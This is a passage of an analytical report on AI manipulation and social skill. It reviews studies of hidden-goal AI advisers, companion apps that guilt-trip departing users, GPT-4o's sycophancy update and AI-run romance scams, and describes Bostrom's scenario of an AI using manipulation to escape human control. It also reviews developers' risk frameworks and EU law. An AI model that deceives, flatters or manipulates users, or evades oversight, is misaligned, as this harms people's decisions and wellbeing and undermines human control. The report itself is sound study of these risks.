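In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues, who also created EmoBench, tested what happens when an AI adviser secretly works against the person it is advising. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that didn't exist or a response of blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser and rated them again.

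One version of the adviser tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics for achieving it. The table shows how often people changed their preferred option.

| Change in preference | Helpful adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
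| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% with the helpful adviser and 62.3% with the hidden goal. On either set of figures, the hidden goal had a large effect, and adding the tactics made no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option. The adviser given only the hidden goal may have come up with some tactics by itself, but it had this effect without expert instruction in psychology.

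The manipulation probably didn't need much social skill either. Participants had no reason to think the adviser was working against them, and most people will consider a product if a seemingly neutral adviser recommends it. At least three-quarters of participants found the manipulative advisers helpful. The tactics may even have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the purchase decisions, 29% of people who talked to the adviser with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the adviser with only a goal.

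Sabour and colleagues say that the adviser with tactics adapted them to exploit people's vulnerabilities. It tried to make people feel good in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of its replies about purchases. But this is adapting to the subject, which is much easier than adapting to the person. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful purchase decisions, so an adviser that could detect low self-esteem would know whom to target, but the results don't show that these advisers did so.

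The decisions were imaginary, and people might be more careful with their own money. There was also no human adviser for comparison, and a dishonest salesperson might have done just as well.

### Manipulating often and manipulating well

A model that often tries to manipulate people may not be good at it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured attempts and success separately. They ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two health supplements. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them.

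In half of those conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear, false promises and false urgency. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the goal.

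This large difference in behaviour made little difference to the results:

- On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the cards did. The version told to manipulate did no better than the other.
- On investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening the views people already leaned towards. It was no better at reversing views or at persuading people to invest their bonus.
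- On health supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more views than either the cards or the other version. The version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening views.

Appeals to guilt and fear may backfire. They were among the model's most common tactics, but people were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained them. People were more likely to change their minds when the model made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged others. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

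The experiments had no group that talked to a model with an openly stated aim, so they can't show how much the secrecy mattered. As in the study by Sabour and colleagues, no human persuaders took part. The results in India also usually differed from those in both Britain and the United States.

Tests that only count manipulative behaviour are a poor guide to how much it influences people. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that one such test, DarkBench, found "dark patterns", designs that steer people against their own interests, in about half of conversations across 14 models. That count doesn't show how many people the models harmed, though failed manipulation still matters because lying to someone is disrespectful even if they don't believe it. *AI Watchdog* also cites evidence that people who recognise a manipulative design still report that it influences them, so warning people may not be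 enough.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer AI characters as friends, partners or confidants, and many earn more when users stay longer. Some users say goodbye before they leave, so the app can detect that they are about to go. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond to these goodbyes. For each app, the researchers ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played a user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

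| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Some companions said the user was leaving too soon or that they would suffer without the user, and some pretended to hold the user back physically. A model wrote the user's side of every conversation, though the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". The apps' replies were real, but the audit doesn't show how often actual users receive such replies.

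De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies work on people. In one experiment, 1,161 Americans chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye, as instructed. The companion answered with a fixed line, and participants could leave or keep chatting.

| Companion's reply | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
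| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative lines kept people longer, and the hint worked best, keeping them for about 80 extra seconds. The paper reports that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times, but this makes the effect sound larger than it is, because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost nothing. Some participants may also have been happy to stay, since they said goodbye only because the researchers told them to.

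Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The companion's hint made them curious, while its other lines mostly drew short, polite or annoyed replies. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One polite participant offered to talk again after eight that evening, even though the companion had just pretended to grab them.

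This kind of manipulation needs almost no social skill, since everyone in a group received the same sentence whatever they had said before. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on attachment. The lines take advantage of ordinary curiosity and politeness. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a later paper on companions that resist users' attempts to leave, calls such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships.

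Hints of something to come were the most effective line, but they made up only 16% of the apps' manipulative replies, while complaints that the user was leaving too soon made up 34%. A company that tested its replies on millions of users could easily make them more effective. It would also have a commercial reason to choose the hint. When 1,137 other people read the exchanges, the lines about needing or grabbing the user made them more inclined to give up the app, but the hint did not.

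It is less clear whether the companies intended any of this. A model trained on romantic fiction and role-play may produce a clingy goodbye without anyone asking for one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues from Flourish's clean record that such manipulation is a design choice. Flourish does show that a companion app can avoid manipulation, but it also differs from the other apps in being a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

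### Flattery on a large scale

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI said it had started rewarding the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the training that had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off.

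Here too, the model needed very little social skill. A skilled flatterer chooses compliments that the other person will believe, but this model praised almost anything. Users still liked the praise enough to give individual conversations good ratings, though it seemed ridiculous when people compared examples.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. If the flattery had led one in 10,000 of them into a bad decision, that would have been 50,000 people. Nobody can tell the actual number, because the episode was brief and had no comparison group.

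Flattery can also do the most harm to vulnerable people even if the model does nothing to identify them. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues described earlier, models trained to sound warm made more errors when users said they were sad. The models didn't have to infer the sadness, because users had stated it.

### Attachment and dependence

People can become strongly attached to a chatbot with modest abilities. De Freitas and colleagues recount that users of Replika reported something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play from the app in 2023. The models behind such apps were far weaker then than they are today. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes how dependence can build up as spending time with a chatbot increases emotional reliance on it, which leads people to spend more time with it.

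Researchers at OpenAI and MIT looked for emotional dependence on ChatGPT in two linked studies in 2025. In one, they searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use and found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. In the other, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people.

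This doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how much to chat. If lonely people chatted for 40 minutes a day and everyone else for 10, heavy users would be lonelier than light users even if chatting had no effect on anyone. The study can show the effects of using text or voice and of different kinds of conversation, because the researchers assigned those at random.

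Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of relationship-seeking AI in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In trials with 3,532 people, they altered a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with users, and randomly assigned people to the versions. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but became more attached to them. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to people's psychological or social health.

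The researchers changed how much the model sought a relationship without changing how well it understood people, so attachment can grow without any improvement in social skill. But moderately relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment than strongly relationship-seeking ones. A companion that could judge how much warmth each person wanted might create more attachment than one that was equally warm to everybody.

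Not everyone finds chatbots unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. But people who join a trial may be less lonely than those who seek out a companion app, and 183 people are too few to reveal much about rare cases of severe dependence.

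Self-selection also makes the benefits hard to measure. The same paper mentions a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but the survey has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened to those students without the app.

Dependence may do most of its harm by making other mistakes worse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that bad advice may have more influence when it comes from a trusted confidant. If the colleague who missed out on promotion has told a chatbot about her boss every night for a year, she may take its encouragement to resign more seriously than the same words from a search engine. This can go badly even if the chatbot has no hidden goal and isn't especially perceptive.

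### Fraud

Fraudsters can use AI without relying on its social skill. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues. The fraud depended on copying faces and voices, and on the employee's willingness to follow instructions from people he believed were his superiors.

Romance scams depend much more on conversation, because the scammer spends weeks building a relationship by text before asking for money, often for a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and found that scam organisations already use language models widely. They also ran a week-long experiment in which participants chatted with either an AI agent or a human operator without knowing which. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with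 its requests, compared with 18% for the human operators.

This is the best evidence here that conversational ability makes a model better at exploiting people, because the agent had to keep a relationship going for days rather than send a single line. But it doesn't show that the agent found and used anyone's weaknesses. Steady attention and friendly replies may be enough to win a stranger's trust, and a model can provide both to thousands of people at once.

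## Arguments about the ceiling of social skill and whether it is a separate danger

The most persuasive models in the trials won over about half of the people who opposed a policy, and most of the change in opinion faded within a year. Some people expect later systems to do far better and fear that social skill will become dangerous in its own right. Trials of current models can't settle whether they are right. Much depends on whether a persuader is limited mainly by its own ability or by the people it is trying to persuade.

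### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among six abilities that could help an AI system take control of the world. The others were hacking, strategy, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, the system would use social manipulation to win support, escape human control and steer what people do.

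Bostrom sets a far higher standard than any definition of "superhuman" used so far in this report. He counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that could out-argue every living debater might still not qualify, because civilisation also has journalists, courts, rival campaigns and other AI systems.

In October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. Models have since beaten expert persuaders in typed conversations with strangers, so he was right about that task. Nobody has shown the same for persuasion in general, which includes persuading family members about serious decisions such as marriage.

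The best reasons to expect further progress in AI social skill are practical. A model that keeps records can bring up what an employee said about her boss in March. It can discuss the same worry with her for the fortieth time without losing patience, while also talking to everyone else in her department.

An AI system could also learn from far more experience than any person has. Suppose that one way of replying to undecided people works 50% of the time and another works 51% of the time. To have a good chance of finding out which is better, someone would have to try each about 39,000 times. A canvasser who has 10,000 conversations in a career would never have enough to tell, but a company whose model has a million a day could find out in about two hours and then test another small change.

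This works much better for immediate results, such as whether someone keeps chatting, than for delayed ones, such as whether someone who resigned is glad of it a year later. A company that relied on quick results might therefore end up with a model that is excellent at holding people's attention but no better at changing their lives.

Altman has also raised the possibility that AI could persuade people without anyone intending it. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worried about one model that talks with the whole world, learns from those conversations and "subtly convinces you of something". The economist Tyler Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people hard to persuade.

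Cowen may be right about individuals, but Altman's scenario could happen without any one person changing much. If a thousand career advisers each slightly favour telling people to resign or to stay, their biases largely cancel out across the country. If everyone consults the same model and it slightly favours resigning, the bias runs in the same direction for all of them, so the model could have a large effect on society with quite ordinary social skill.

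### Reasons to expect a low one

People may already be close to the limit of persuasive skill. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about AI and political power, points out that persuading others has long helped people to have children, so evolution has probably refined this skill much more than mathematical ability. On this view, AI should surpass people at mathematics long before it does at persuasion, which is the opposite of Altman's prediction.

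The argument has some force, but evolution also refined running, and cars are faster than people. Human persuasion developed in small groups who met face to face, so evolution could not have prepared anyone to conduct a million written conversations and compare the results.

Missing information is a harder obstacle. Suppose the colleague is staying in her job to live near her ill father, and she has told nobody. A model could guess that she has some private reason, but however intelligent it was, it could not deduce this one from her messages about work. She may also not have decided whether to resign, and a remark someone makes on the train next week could settle it.

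A reputation for persuasiveness can also make a persuader less persuasive. Suppose the colleague thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Her usual adviser can make a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so when he convinces her, she should be 80% sure that he is right. If she knows that another persuader can make a convincing case for 99% of claims, true or false, its case gives her no reason to move from 50%.

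This protects people only if they know what they are dealing with. A model that gave someone honest advice for a year would earn their trust, and its owner could then exploit that trust once, on the decision that mattered most.

Persuasion also seems more limited in a single message than in a conversation. Bocconi University describes a study in which small models already matched people at writing one persuasive political message, which suggests a ceiling that larger models won't exceed by much. However, the researchers hadn't trained the models to persuade, and readers couldn't reply. Later experiments with conversation and special training produced larger effects.

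*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a friend's view that power resembles an efficient market, because people notice a new way of gaining influence and push back. The post replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained enormous power anyway, so an AI system only slightly better than such people could do the same by backing many human allies at once and helping those who made progress.

If 100 allies each had a 1% chance of taking over a country, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) if their attempts were independent, but they would compete for the same followers, and the first to be caught would put everyone on guard against the rest. Dictators relied on wars, economic collapse and armed supporters as well as persuasion, so their careers show only what persuasion can achieve in the right circumstances.

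The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a broader objection, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligent machine and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a much bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice. Greater social intelligence might likewise help a machine understand people better without giving it much more power over them.

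### A limit on predicting what people report

Researchers can calculate one ceiling exactly, because it comes from the way they measure feelings. Suppose thousands of people rate how sad they are, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.64, meaning that 64% of the variation in them comes from real differences in sadness and 36% is noise.

Now imagine a system that knows exactly how sad each person is. It still can't predict the noise, so its answers won't match the ratings perfectly. Its correlation with them is the square root of the reliability:

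highest possible correlation = √0.64 = 0.8

If a friend's guesses correlated with the ratings at 0.72, no system could beat that friend by more than 0.08. Researchers who ignored this limit might see 0.72 as far from perfect and conclude that a machine could do much better.

Researchers can raise the limit by asking people more than once and averaging their ratings. With four ratings, the reliability rises to (4 × 0.64) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.64), or about 0.88, and the highest possible correlation to 0.94. The limit also assumes that the noise is random. If people give lower ratings late in the evening whatever they feel, a system that used this pattern could exceed 0.8 by predicting their reports better, without being any better at judging how they feel.

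None of this limits how much a system can influence people. A persuader that talks to millions of people can succeed by being right on average, just as a shop can sell more umbrellas when it rains without knowing each customer's mood.

### Why "how far above people" has no single answer

Even if AI clearly surpassed people, it might be impossible to say by how much. Suppose researchers compare the best human persuader with an AI system on two groups of listeners and get these hypothetical results.

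| Listeners | Best person wins over | AI wins over | Difference in points | Ratio of people won over | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly opposed | 2% | 8% | 6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Undecided | 60% | 80% | 20 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The AI's lead looks more than three times as large among undecided people as among opponents when measured in percentage points, but larger among opponents when measured by either ratio. All these figures are correct, and the results don't show which measure to use.

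*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that on nearly all measures of ability, equal differences in scores needn't mean equal differences in ability, even though a higher score usually means greater ability. For example, someone who gets six questions right isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

Odds of winning provide a real scale, but they measure only winning. The essay's example is chess, where the best programs never lose to people. Their record would make them infinitely better than people, which sounds wrong because much of their advantage comes from never making an obvious mistake. Similarly, a persuader that never got tired, offended or distracted could win nearly every contest without understanding people much better than a good salesperson does.

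Small differences in ability can also produce much larger differences in results. The essay points out that Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times faster than other professional footballers, although the best players can earn many times more money and win many times more trophies than others. In a close enough election, a campaign that persuades one more person in a hundred wins all the power. To judge risk, it is therefore more useful to ask whether a system is skilled enough to do a particular kind of harm than how far it exceeds people.

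### Is social skill a separate danger?

A system with great social skill could be dangerous without social skill being a danger of its own. It might be dangerous only because it was highly capable at everything, in which case precautions against highly capable systems would cover it. The argument for treating social skill separately has three premises:

1. Social skill can run ahead of a model's other abilities.
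2. It gives a model influence that it couldn't get by supplying information.
3. Existing safeguards miss that influence.

The training experiments described earlier support the claim that social skill can improve faster than general ability, because they made small models much better at persuading or comforting without making them larger. The best objection is that these are narrow skills. To manipulate a government over several months, a system would also have to plan, remember and hide what it was doing, so tests of general ability ought to give some warning. Bostrom's account also supports this objection, because a system good at AI research could build social skills for itself.

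That objection applies to the most ambitious schemes but not to smaller ones. A romance scam needs little planning, and a fraudster can supply whatever the model lacks. A model's scores in mathematics and programming are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is for this kind of harm.

The claim about influence is the weakest of the three. AI's lead over experts in the persuasion trials seems to have come mainly from supplying more information faster. If that is typical, the danger comes from the volume of text, and a model with no social skill would be nearly as dangerous as one with a lot of it.

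Whether the AI's advantage comes from social skill or from speed and volume affects which safeguards would help, though one reply is that the distinction makes no practical difference. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the limits that researchers put on the AI's speed and length "artificial", and nobody running a real campaign would impose them. Even so, the danger from volume would be reduced by limiting how many people one operator can contact, not by testing models for empathy.

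A better reply is that some influence involves almost no information. The companion apps' goodbyes and the romance-scam experiment show that a model can influence people through a relationship, but they don't show that this takes much skill.

Safeguards miss this influence partly because the messages may contain nothing suspicious. A filter can look for instructions for making a weapon, but someone can manipulate the colleague with sentences that are all true and kind. Developers also can't simply stop models from influencing people, because many would welcome some uses of that influence. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, quoted by the University of Birmingham, gives the example of persuading people to eat better.

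Society has long had defences against persuasive people, and some of them also work against persuasive AI. Laws against fraud apply whoever writes the messages, and a company can look for thousands of accounts that are promoting the same story. These defences work well against organised campaigns on a company's own service, but poorly against criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers, where the developer can't see the conversations. They also don't help with Altman's accidental persuasion, because there would be no culprit and each conversation would look normal.

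The argument therefore gives good reason to test social skill separately, since general tests can miss it and filters can't easily stop it, but much less reason to expect social skill alone to cause a catastrophe.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI originally treated persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk, alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It removed persuasion in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category by then.

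OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks an ability only if its potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause in the same way without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet these five criteria, but doesn't assess it against each one.

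The criteria hardest for persuasion to meet are probably severity and immediate or irreversible harm. Propaganda could contribute to a war that killed thousands, but only through many other people's decisions, and those people would have time to change course. The trials suggest that persuasion does meet the criterion of being measurable.

OpenAI still addresses the problem, but now through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework also mentions social skill as a means to other harms. Its list of abilities that need more research includes carrying out a cyberattack without human direction, with "successful social engineering attacks when needed".

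Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI didn't even put persuasion on its research list. This criticism is fair, because the list is for risks that, like persuasion, don't yet meet the five criteria but might later.

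### Why Google added a threshold

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to the dangerous abilities for which it sets a "critical capability level", a point beyond which a model needs extra precautions. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but still calls it exploratory.

A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google gives no figure for how large a change is substantial. A 13-point shift in a survey might qualify if it lasted until an election, but might not if it faded first. Google could release a model that had reached the threshold only after preparing a safety case, a reasoned argument that the company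 had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Google agrees with OpenAI that manipulation causes harm slowly and that society can defend itself, but it uses those points to argue against the most expensive measures for preventing model theft rather than to leave manipulation out. In 2026 it nevertheless raised its recommended security level to guard better against criminal groups and dishonest employees.

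The threshold covers only people who misuse a model. It wouldn't apply to a popular model that shifted everyone's opinions without anyone intending it.

### What European law covers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as a risk alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It asks companies to define measurable levels for each risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

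Manipulation returned to OpenAI's official documents in May 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework explains how OpenAI complies with European and Californian law, and it lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out three risk levels for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand, because the danger lies in organised campaigns.

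This argument has some merit, since a test can't reproduce an election. But monitoring detects a campaign only after it has begun, and it can't replace a measurable risk threshold. OpenAI (2026) also says that it still bases its management of the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion. In August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in an upcoming model. It has no equivalent threshold for manipulation that could prompt such an announcement.

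The AI Act itself bans certain uses of AI, whatever the model's abilities. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

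These conditions leave out a lot. A companion app that uses a guilt-inducing goodbye to keep someone chatting for another minute probably doesn't cause significant harm each time. The colleague's low opinion of herself after missing a promotion isn't clearly one of the listed vulnerabilities, though it might be the easiest one to exploit. But a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to distort her behaviour, because the ban also covers practices that distort it unintentionally.

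The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. They ban these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and require whoever uses one elsewhere to tell the people exposed to it. If the colleague worked in Paris, her employer couldn't use a webcam to detect that she was upset. The ban wouldn't cover a chatbot that inferred this from her typed messages, although models can often read feelings well from text alone.
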